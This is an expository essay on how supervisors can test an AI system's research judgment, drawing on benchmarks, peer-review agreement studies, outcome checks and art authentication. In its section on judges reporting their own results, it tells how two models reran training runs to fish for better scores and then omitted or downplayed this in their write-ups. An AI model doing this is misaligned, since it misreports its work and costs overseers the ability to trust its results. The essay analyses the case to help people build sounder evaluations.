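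Talking to a colleague may help researchers find out which of their opinions they can defend, which would make "strong" confidence more reliable after the conversation than before. In support of this, averaging the solo scores of strongly confident researchers with those of their partners gave 57 per cent agreement, no better than the 59 per cent for the confident researchers alone. So if the conversations helped, they did more than pool two opinions. But the rise from 59 to 68 per cent could be luck, because it rests on so few comparisons that its margin of error is about 16 points either way.

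Confidence may also be a worse guide to accuracy in other fields. Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management to guess the tier of the journal that had published an idea. Confident participants were no more accurate than the rest, and neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic improved accuracy.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, including pairs written for different questions. The two-point rule raised agreement from 64 to 79 per cent for proposals on different questions and from 68 to 83 per cent for proposals on the same question, though only 18 same-question comparisons remained. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 surviving pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances,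 which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

The headline figure of 77 per cent estimates how often other researchers agreed with the labels on these 92 pairs. Often nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the team took a score for each proposal from someone who had rated it, possibly a different person for each, and checked whether the label favoured the higher-scoring proposal. The estimate excludes seven pairs with tied scores. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83 per cent, based on only 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

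The 77 per cent figure is uncertain. It could have been anywhere from 70 to 82 per cent, depending on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removed. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70 per cent on the remaining 52 pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could do well partly by matching that person's preferences.

Converting 77 per cent agreement into 87 per cent accuracy is also risky here, because the formula assumes two equally good judges. The labels come from strongly confident researchers, whereas the people checking them could have any level of confidence. If the labels were right 95 per cent of the time, the checkers would need to be right only 80 per cent of the time to produce the same agreement.

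Filtering makes the labels more dependable by removing the close calls. That is reasonable for a test of AI models, but the programme officer's choice is hard because A and B are both competent, and filtering would probably have removed a pair like that. The 53 per cent agreement among researchers working alone is a better guide to how much a single colleague's opinion will help her.

Low agreement among raters can also make a comparison uninformative. When the same team asked raters to choose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, they chose each kind about half the time. But the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the even split mostly to noise rather than to equal quality. These raters had not reported their confidence or discussed their choices.

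### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model, Fable 5, to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The shares are approximate because another classifier might have sorted the disagreements differently. The last column lists what might settle each kind.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Doing the research |
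| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Possibly nothing |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

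Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for about a third of the disagreements. Two people can clear up most of these in a few minutes. The largest group of disagreements is about forecasts, and discussion can sharpen these but can't resolve them.

When experts weigh the same qualities differently, it is harder to call either of them mistaken. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was the simplest first step on its topic, and her partner disliked it because it wasn't novel. They understood each other and agreed to disagree. The formula for accuracy doesn't apply to a case like this because, as Hume allowed, neither judge has to be wrong.

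If the programme officer's colleague prefers B, she should ask him why before she treats his preference as evidence against the system's judgment. He may have missed a paragraph, or he may care more about novelty than the foundation does. She can correct for either once she knows about it.

### What 92 pairs can show about a model

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the labels 60 per cent of the time.

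A model that guessed at random on each of the 92 pairs would score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points. Roughly 95 per cent of such scores fall within two standard errors, so luck can move a result by about ten points either way. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. Halving the ten-point margin would take about four times as many pairs.

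Testing 19 models makes it more likely that at least one will score well by luck. If 19 people judged the 92 pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would score nearly 60 per cent on average. The models' scores average 52 per cent and vary about as much as the coin-tossers' would. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think any of these models has better research taste than another. The models may still have some taste, because one whose true rate was 65 per cent could easily score 60 on only 92 pairs.

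The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat stronger than its headline score alone. Its accuracy rose from 48 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 60 per cent at the highest, and it scored 62 per cent on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most common proposals. But both results come from the same small pool of pairs, so they are weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

The gap between the best model and the researchers is probably real, but it may be smaller than the difference between 60 and 77. On those 52 pairs, the best model scored 62 and the researchers about 70. Unlike the models, the researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, and a researcher working alone might have done much worse. On 16 of the pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the label, so a model that agreed with them was marked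 wrong.

When two proposals answered the same question, some of the models' errors came from a tendency to favour the more direct answer, although they were instructed to judge the ideas on their merits. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. Only 18 pairs were of this kind, but a supervisor can test for this tendency. If the foundation's system recommends A because A follows the wording of the funding call more closely, its recommendation may change when she leaves the call out.

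### How far peer reviewers agree

Reviewers also disagree in fields more established than AI safety. The most direct evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9 per cent) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23 per cent) in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

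The 2021 committees thus agreed on 77 per cent of papers, the same figure as in TASTE. It is a much weaker result. Each committee accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 65 per cent, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

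For NeurIPS, kappa is (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.34. Chance agreement in TASTE is 0.5, so the same 77 per cent gives a kappa of 0.54. Gong and colleagues also cite an average kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) calculated that average by combining studies of 19,443 manuscripts.

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh, because it can be low when nearly all verdicts fall into one category, even if the judges rarely differ. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that other statistics show more agreement among reviewers, and finds that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. Their recommendations were not associated with how often other researchers later cited the articles.

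Agreement also depends on the type of question. Gong and colleagues' 48 editors had a kappa of only 0.047 when they sorted ideas into four tiers, barely above chance. A measure that also counts near misses gave 0.307, so the editors had a rough shared sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. Pairwise comparison, which asks which of two items is better, avoids this problem. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, each would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

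Much of this disagreement seems to arise because reviewers notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate claims and estimated that one reviewer raises only about 6 per cent of the issues a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. According to an AI check, the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18 per cent of the concrete criticisms, but the check used the final versions of the papers, which some authors may have corrected in response to the reviews.

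Two reviewers who notice different problems can disagree and both be useful. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for a study of grant reviewers, argues that some disagreement is desirable because no reviewer has a complete overview of a field. A foundation that chose reviewers who tend to agree might end up with people who all overlook the same flaw. The completed study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the factors it examined had small effects. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but there is no obvious reason why sharing a gender would make them more accurate.

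Shared prejudice is a particular worry with panels of AI judges, because different models learn from much of the same text. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can agree with one another significantly more than the NeurIPS committees did. This is an improvement for a supervisor who wants the same proposal to get the same answer each time, but the agreement may come from shared prejudices. Gong and colleagues' models agreed with one another far more than the human experts did, as one would expect of models trained on the same publication records.

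Shared guidance creates a similar trade-off for people. Liu and colleagues tested a checklist that draws every reviewer's attention to the same issues. They measured error as the distance from the average opinion of all eligible reviewers, and split it into the variance between panels and the square of any bias that the checklist introduced. In simulations with AI reviewers, the checklist reduced the error of a three-person panel by 58 per cent on NeurIPS papers and 21 per cent on papers from another conference. It brought the panel's opinion closer to that of the full pool of reviewers, but it does not correct errors that the whole field shares.

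### When agreement comes too easily

Agreement also depends on how much the items differ in quality. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes earlier research in which reviewers' scores for the same application were often barely related. Several of those studies looked only at strong applications, such as the top 18 per cent, and agreement was higher when researchers included the full range. These findings, like Hodgson's results with wine judges, are a reason to rely on colleagues more for rejecting hopeless proposals than for choosing between two finalists.

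A benchmark can go wrong in the opposite direction by pairing items that differ too much in quality. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, assembled 250 pairs of items from visual design, branding, books and technology, and asked three experts which item in each pair was better. The experts were unanimous on 247 pairs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the pairs being easy. All five AI models they tested scored 100 per cent on branding, books and technology, so those categories couldn't distinguish one model from another.

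Their first version, TasteBench, had worse faults. The better item was listed first in 95.6 per cent of pairs, so always choosing the first item scored 0.956. Using only the filenames scored 0.912, because some contained words that gave away the answer. Wu and colleagues found these faults themselves and shuffled the order before testing the models, so the models' high scores did not come from position.

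Both faults are easy to fix once someone looks for them. A supervisor can check for them by testing a judge that obviously has no taste, such as a rule that always picks the first or the longer proposal. If this judge agrees with the experts nearly as often as the AI does, the AI's agreement is poor evidence of taste. Position can also sway the AI itself. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average.

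### Whose agreement counts

So far the judges have all been experts of roughly the same kind. With writing, a supervisor may have to choose between experts and the intended readers as judges, and these groups can prefer different things.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing. A group of 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and a group of 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

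When the models worked only from instructions and a few examples, the trained writers preferred the AI excerpt's writing about a quarter of the time, while the general readers preferred it about 57 per cent of the time. The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41, against 0.08).

The writers' higher agreement may mean that they notice things other readers miss, or that they learned to dislike the same things in similar writing programmes. There is some evidence for the first explanation, because the writers tended to reject excerpts that an AI detector also flagged, and the density of clichés accounted for part of that pattern. But agreement alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Nor does the general readers' low agreement prove that they are incompetent judges, since people who want different things from a story will judge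 it differently however carefully they read.

The researchers then trained one of the models, ChatGPT, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing, the trained writers 58 per cent of the time and the general readers 70 per cent. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) counted majority votes in a similar comparison and found that the gap between experts and lay judges on quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after such training.

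Agreement among the trained writers also rose, to a kappa of 0.67, while agreement among general readers stayed near 0.12. The group with the more consistent taste had therefore reversed its preference, apparently because the new excerpts lacked the clichés and other habits it had disliked. The trained writers' earlier verdict was good evidence about the prose that AI models produced from instructions, but a publisher would have been wrong to apply it to AI writing in general.

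A supervisor still has to decide which group's preferences the system should serve. A publisher choosing a holiday thriller has good reason to ask the general readers, even though they agree so little, and to ask many of them. The editor of a literary magazine might reasonably care more about what 28 trained writers prefer. Neither can make this choice by measuring agreement more precisely, because both groups may be reporting their own preferences accurately.

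## Checking a judgment against later results

When the programme officer asks other people about proposals A and B, she collects opinions, however carefully she chooses the people. If the recommendation of A is a forecast, she can also fund A and see what happens. In an outcome check like this, a judge makes a choice, someone carries it out, and the supervisor scores the result.

A supervisor can learn little about a judgment from one result, because the result also depends on how well the team carried out the idea. A fair test has to hold the quality of the work constant while the judge makes many choices. Machine learning is one of the few fields where researchers can do this quickly and with little computing, because an experiment may take an hour on one computer and produce a numerical result.

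### Separating the choice from the work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a test that scores models by the results of the experiments they choose. TASTE, a different test with a similar name, scored models against researchers' preferences.

The model under test plays the Researcher. It receives a problem, such as curating data to train a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the results. The Researcher interprets the report and decides what to try next. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so the Researcher isn't penalised for programming badly. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

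For the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and then played the Researcher with the same Coder and budgets, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

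The compute multiplier is the GPU time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach the same score. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score from 40 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never reaches that score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and combined the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1.

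The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is roughly like matching in 17 hours what the expert did in 40, with a plausible range from 9 to 35 hours. The range is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. But even the low end is above 1, and the comparison favoured the humans, because it used the best human attempt at each task but the average of all the model's attempts.

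How fast taste seems to be improving depends heavily on which result is scored. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. One possible reason is that scores tend to improve slowly late in a run, so a model only slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. A supervisor who pays for GPU time could therefore judge the same runs differently from one who wants the best possible result.

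Jaffe and Sherburn warn that they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the Researcher can check its progress on validation data that closely resemble the final test. Real research seldom offers these conditions. To see how much this mattered, they made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder would calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so comparing these figures with human results is unfair to the models. But a fall of about half in both models is what we would expect if much of their apparent taste came from responding well to frequent scores.

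TasteVal also gives the Researcher the problem to solve. Jaffe and Sherburn count deciding which problems are worth solving as part of research taste, but they don't measure it. Choosing between A and B is mostly a decision about which problem is worth solving.

### When the judge reports its own results

Checking a judgment against its outcome depends on an accurate report of that outcome, and the system that made the choice often writes the report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which this became a serious problem. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. It knew a large improvement was possible because human researchers had recently published one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The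 two models had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15 per cent, a gain that apparently came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated training runs with almost no changes and kept the good scores. The best of ten identical runs will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

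A supervisor who saw only the final scores would have credited both models with taste they hadn't shown. She needs to know how many attempts it took to get a result, and she should hide the final test from the system. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the test scores from the Researcher, used an AI auditor to look for cheating in every run, and confirmed the flagged cases by hand. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn did notice a more innocent version of the same weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. In the strongest human runs they reviewed, the expert first measured how much the score varied from run to run and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that.

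Even an honest result can mislead when the same system chooses an idea and tests it. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Published work had already shown that the technique could succeed, so the model gave up a good idea because of its own results. Anyone who had seen only those experiments would probably have done the same.

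MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) covers a similar test, which Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who had written those papers scored the agents' work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. Kirgis and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor judgment, including a poor sense of what would be worth publishing and an inability to abandon approaches that weren't working. Two papers are a very small sample, and the scorers may have been hard to impress because they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

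These failures seem to conflict with Opus 5.5's success against experts in TasteVal. One reason may be that Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models Epoch AI started with. Another may be that Epoch AI's test requires more novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' official submissions with the existing literature, and it found no new component in any of them or in the human submissions. A Researcher can do very well on TasteVal by combining known methods skilfully, whereas Epoch AI asked for a method that the models didn't already know.

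### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The programme officer has to judge a proposal before anyone has run an experiment. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared such judgments with ratings of the finished work. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated research ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a randomly assigned idea from those topics. They each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers rated the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

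| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before the work and lower on all four after it. The AI ideas' scores fell more on every measure, and the difference in the falls is statistically significant each time. The reversal is less certain. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, human ideas end up significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of one project aren't independent, because they all depend on how that project went. If each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore gives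 good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

Reviewers' comments suggest how the illusion arose. Before the experiments, they often rated an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a paper on the idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might prove useless. Once there were results, almost every reviewer took them into account. They also noticed problems that the proposals already had, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing requirements.

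Another possible explanation is that the researchers made the AI ideas worse while carrying them out. Si and colleagues allowed changes to experimental details but not to the central method. The AI often proposed large studies with human raters, which had excited reviewers. In six projects, the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

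Ratings given before the work mostly correlated weakly with ratings given after it. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so a foundation that funded the AI ideas reviewers found most exciting would have tended to get projects they later found less exciting. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, the officer has reason to ask what her reviewers are assuming, and she can ask them to rate separately how exciting an idea would be if it worked and how likely it is to work.

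The second set of ratings was better informed than the first, but it was still expert opinion rather than a pure measure of results. The AI ideas lost a full point on novelty, even though running an experiment can't make an idea less new. Reviewers may recognise earlier work more easily when they read a full paper, or disappointing results may have made them harsher about everything else.

### Comparing proposals with what a field did next

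Paying 43 researchers to carry out ideas is expensive. It is cheaper to compare ideas with work that a field has done anyway. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents access to the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

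Zhong and colleagues scored how well the AI proposals matched 2026 papers in two ways. The first was whether a proposal cited the same earlier work as one of the papers. For the second, a language model reduced each document to its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a judge model compared the documents on each part, giving more weight to rare agreements. Researchers don't duplicate one another much, so the team also scored the 2026 papers against each other and used the result as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. They matched the human papers much more closely on what to study and why than on how to study it.

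A higher score may not mean better taste. What a field publishes depends on what researchers thought was best, but also on what they could get funded, finish in time and get past reviewers. A system that shares the field's prejudices will score well, while one with an idea the field takes up only in 2035 will get no credit for it. The same doubt applies to citation counts, which developers can also use as a training signal.

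The officer may even have reason to avoid a good match. If several groups will pursue A whether or not she funds it, her grant changes little, and the money could be better spent on a sound proposal that nobody else would try.

Zhong and colleagues anticipated the objection that unmatched proposals might be good ideas the field had overlooked. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. They rated the proposals' chance of success from 0 to 100. Proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54, and those that matched none averaged 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

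That conclusion seems too strong. The matched and unmatched proposals scored almost the same on overall quality, at 39 and 38. The success ratings were also predictions, and similar predictions turned out poorly when Si and colleagues had ideas carried out. The comparison with human papers, which averaged 71 for success, is uneven because the human researchers had already done the work and had presumably dropped many failed approaches before anyone outside saw them, while nobody had tried the AI's proposals. Hiding the source also didn't work very well, since reviewers correctly labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86 per cent of their reviews of them.

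The results for individual models are the clearest sign that matching more human ideas does not necessarily mean higher quality. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings from reviewers, 22.5 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest, 46.9. Llama's matches were mostly on problems and motivations, where a fairly generic statement may be enough to match someone's idea. Reviewers rated only 16 proposals from each model, so a larger sample could change the exact ranking, but the gap between these two models is large.

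A judgment that matches later work is best read as a correct forecast of what the field would do. Such forecasts can help researchers avoid being scooped. But agreement with later work is limited as evidence of taste in the same way as agreement among experts.

### Judging a step that nobody took

In the studies so far, someone carried out the AI's choice or at least compared it with completed human work. Many claims about AI judgment have weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's best model in April 2026, Mythos Preview, proposed a better next step than a human researcher 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025.

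The comparison used real sessions from January to March 2026, in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher took the work off course. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged their proposals.

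Anthropic chose all 129 moments because the human had made a poor choice, and it says plainly that the result isn't a like-for-like comparison. In a footnote it gives the result for a separate set of 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose every moment in a session were of one of these two kinds, and that d is the share where the human was about to take a detour. Then the share of moments where the AI's step wins would be:

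0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

This is above one half only if d, the share of moments at which the researchers went wrong, is more than about 68 per cent. Researchers who went wrong that often would have trouble finishing their work, so the two figures together suggest that the humans still chose better steps overall.

Hindsight could also bias the judge. It had access to the outcome of the human's step, but nobody had carried out the AI's step, which might have led to a worse detour. An untested alternative will tend to look better than a known failure and worse than a known success. Anthropic offers the second set of moments as a check on bias in the judge. This check rules out a judge that always favours Claude's suggestions, but not one that mostly goes by whether the human's choice worked, since such a judge would also produce a high figure in the first set and a low one in the second.

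The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, because the selection of moments and the judge's hindsight affected both models. But with 129 moments, a gap of 13 points is only about two standard errors. A stronger test would return to the same point in each session, carry out both steps, and compare the results. This would take more work, but it should often be possible for tasks done entirely on a computer.

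### Delay and luck

Si and colleagues gave their researchers a three-month window for small projects about prompting. At the rates they paid, the fees alone came to about $120,000. The officer may have to wait five or ten years to find out how A went.

AI can shorten the wait for results in some fields by carrying out the work it chooses. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that implements ideas from language models and tests them in many parallel experiments. A search that learned from the results found a method for further training a language model. The method scored 69.4 per cent, against 48.0 per cent for the baseline. This approach works when an experiment gives a clear score quickly, but it would not shorten a study that follows patients for ten years.

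After a long wait, supervisors also end up checking the judgment of a system that nobody uses any more. The AI-generated ideas in Si and colleagues' study came from a model that developers had replaced several times by the end of 2026. If the recent trend on TasteVal continued, a model released a year after another would have sixteen times its compute multiplier. A supervisor can avoid this problem by testing the new system on old cases with known results, but only if the system didn't learn those results in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on Epoch AI's task, but Owen and Bye attributed most of that to the model having memorised the paper it was supposed to rediscover.

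Luck makes the wait longer still. Suppose 40 per cent of the projects one judge picks succeed, compared with 30 per cent of another's. That difference would be valuable to a foundation, but to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the officer would need results from about 350 grants chosen by each judge. If each judge chose 20 grants a year, that would take more than 17 years. Jaffe and Sherburn could reduce the effect of luck by running every task six times from the beginning, but a foundation can't rerun a project it has funded.

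A supervisor can evaluate the system better by scoring more than success or failure. If the system gives a probability and a reason for each recommendation ("B's method will not work on samples this small"), she can check many smaller predictions, some of them within months. But these predictions may cover only the easy parts of the judgment, and a system that is right about sample sizes may be unable to predict which result would matter.

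### The options that nobody tried

If the foundation funds A and turns down B, it will never see what B would have produced. It has the same problem when it judges the AI's whole record. Suppose the AI recommends ten proposals and rejects ten, and seven of the recommended ones succeed. Seven of the rejected ones might have succeeded too, in which case the recommendations added nothing. In a field where most competent projects succeed, such a record could look good for years.

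Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, so researchers also carried out ideas that reviewers had disliked. A foundation could similarly set aside a few grants a year for proposals that the AI had rejected, chosen by lottery from those that passed a basic competence check. If the lottery winners did as well as the AI's choices, the officer would have reason to doubt that the AI was picking better proposals. But two such grants a year would give her only 20 results in a decade, far too few to detect a modest difference. She would also have to explain to her board why the foundation was funding work that its own AI had rejected.

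Following rejected applicants who find money elsewhere is cheaper but less reliable, because another funder chose them and they are probably better than the typical rejected applicant. Poor results from this group count in the AI's favour, but good results are harder to interpret.

### Decisions too dangerous to learn from

Some choices can't be left to trial and error because one bad result would be unacceptable. Suppose an AI system advises a laboratory on which experiments with a dangerous pathogen are safe enough to run. The laboratory wouldn't test the system's judgment by letting it approve a range of experiments and seeing which ones caused an outbreak.

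A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks when the harm is rare. If the system has approved 100 similar experiments without an accident, the risk per experiment could still be as high as 3 per cent, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no accidents in 100 experiments. Three hundred clean results would lower the upper limit to 1 per cent, which may still be far too high.

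The usual way to check a judgment is to test it on something smaller and safer. Anthropic describes a project in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. A small test can't show whether it resembles the real case closely enough, so someone has to judge that in advance.

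## How art authentication tests the expert eye

No later result can show whether Rembrandt painted a particular portrait, and no witnesses are alive. People who buy and exhibit old art still have to decide who made it, often with millions of dollars at stake. For about a century, they have checked the opinions of experts who judge by eye against archives and laboratory tests. The programme officer can do something similar when someone can check part of the AI's judgment another way, for instance by reanalysing proposal B's preliminary data.

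### What each kind of evidence can prove

An attribution is the claim that a particular artist made a particular work. The oldest method of attribution is connoisseurship, which relies on a trained eye. In CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023), the Rubens scholar Nils Büttner describes it as comparison with works whose attribution is as secure as possible. He admits that the comparison is only as good as the works the connoisseur picks, and that the choice is subjective. In the nineteenth century, Giovanni Morelli tried to base attributions on small details such as ears and fingernails, but many connoisseurs start from an overall impression and look for reasons afterwards.

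Provenance is the documented history of a work's ownership. Records that led back to the artist's studio would come close to settling an attribution, but most old paintings have gaps in their history. An early inventory may list a painting of a woman with a letter without giving its size or painter. A record can also refer to a different version of the same picture, or it can be a forgery.

Technical study covers the materials and how the artist used them. Tree rings date the wood of a panel, chemical analysis identifies pigments, and X-rays and infrared images show what lies beneath the surface. Such tests can often rule an artist out. Nobody made the pigment Prussian blue before about 1704, so a portrait with Prussian blue in its original paint can't be by Rembrandt, who died in 1669. But the tests can seldom prove that a particular artist made a work, because pupils and copyists used the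 same materials. Büttner points out that Rubens and his assistants painted on panels from the same batch and used paint from the same pot. Rubens charged twice as much for his own pictures as for his workshop's, and today the prices can differ by a factor of ten thousand.

A simple formula shows why passing a test can mean so much or so little:

Odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the master made it / chance of this result if someone else did)

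Suppose a portrait seems equally likely to be by Rembrandt, a pupil or a nineteenth-century forger. A test then shows that the pigments match those used in Rembrandt's workshop. A picture by Rembrandt or a pupil would almost always pass this test, while perhaps one forgery in twenty would. The result makes the forger twenty times less likely relative to Rembrandt, but it doesn't help distinguish Rembrandt from the pupil. The chance that Rembrandt painted the portrait rises from 33 to about 49 per cent, and more tests of this kind can't raise it above 50.

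Technical study is more useful when it reveals how a picture was composed. A painter inventing a composition may move a figure's arm halfway through, and an X-ray can show the arm in its first position. A copyist has little reason to make such a change, though a pupil inventing his own picture has as much reason to make one as his master does.

### The Getty kouros

In September 1983 a marble statue arrived in seven pieces at the J. Paul Getty Museum in California. It was a kouros, a standing nude youth of a type that Greek sculptors carved in the seventh and sixth centuries BC. The dealer wanted nine and a half million for it, according to Artnet News' *Artful Tom, a Memoir*, in which the former museum director Thomas Hoving describes his campaign against the statue. The Getty bought it in 1985 after long scientific tests, though some of the first experts to see it distrusted it at once.

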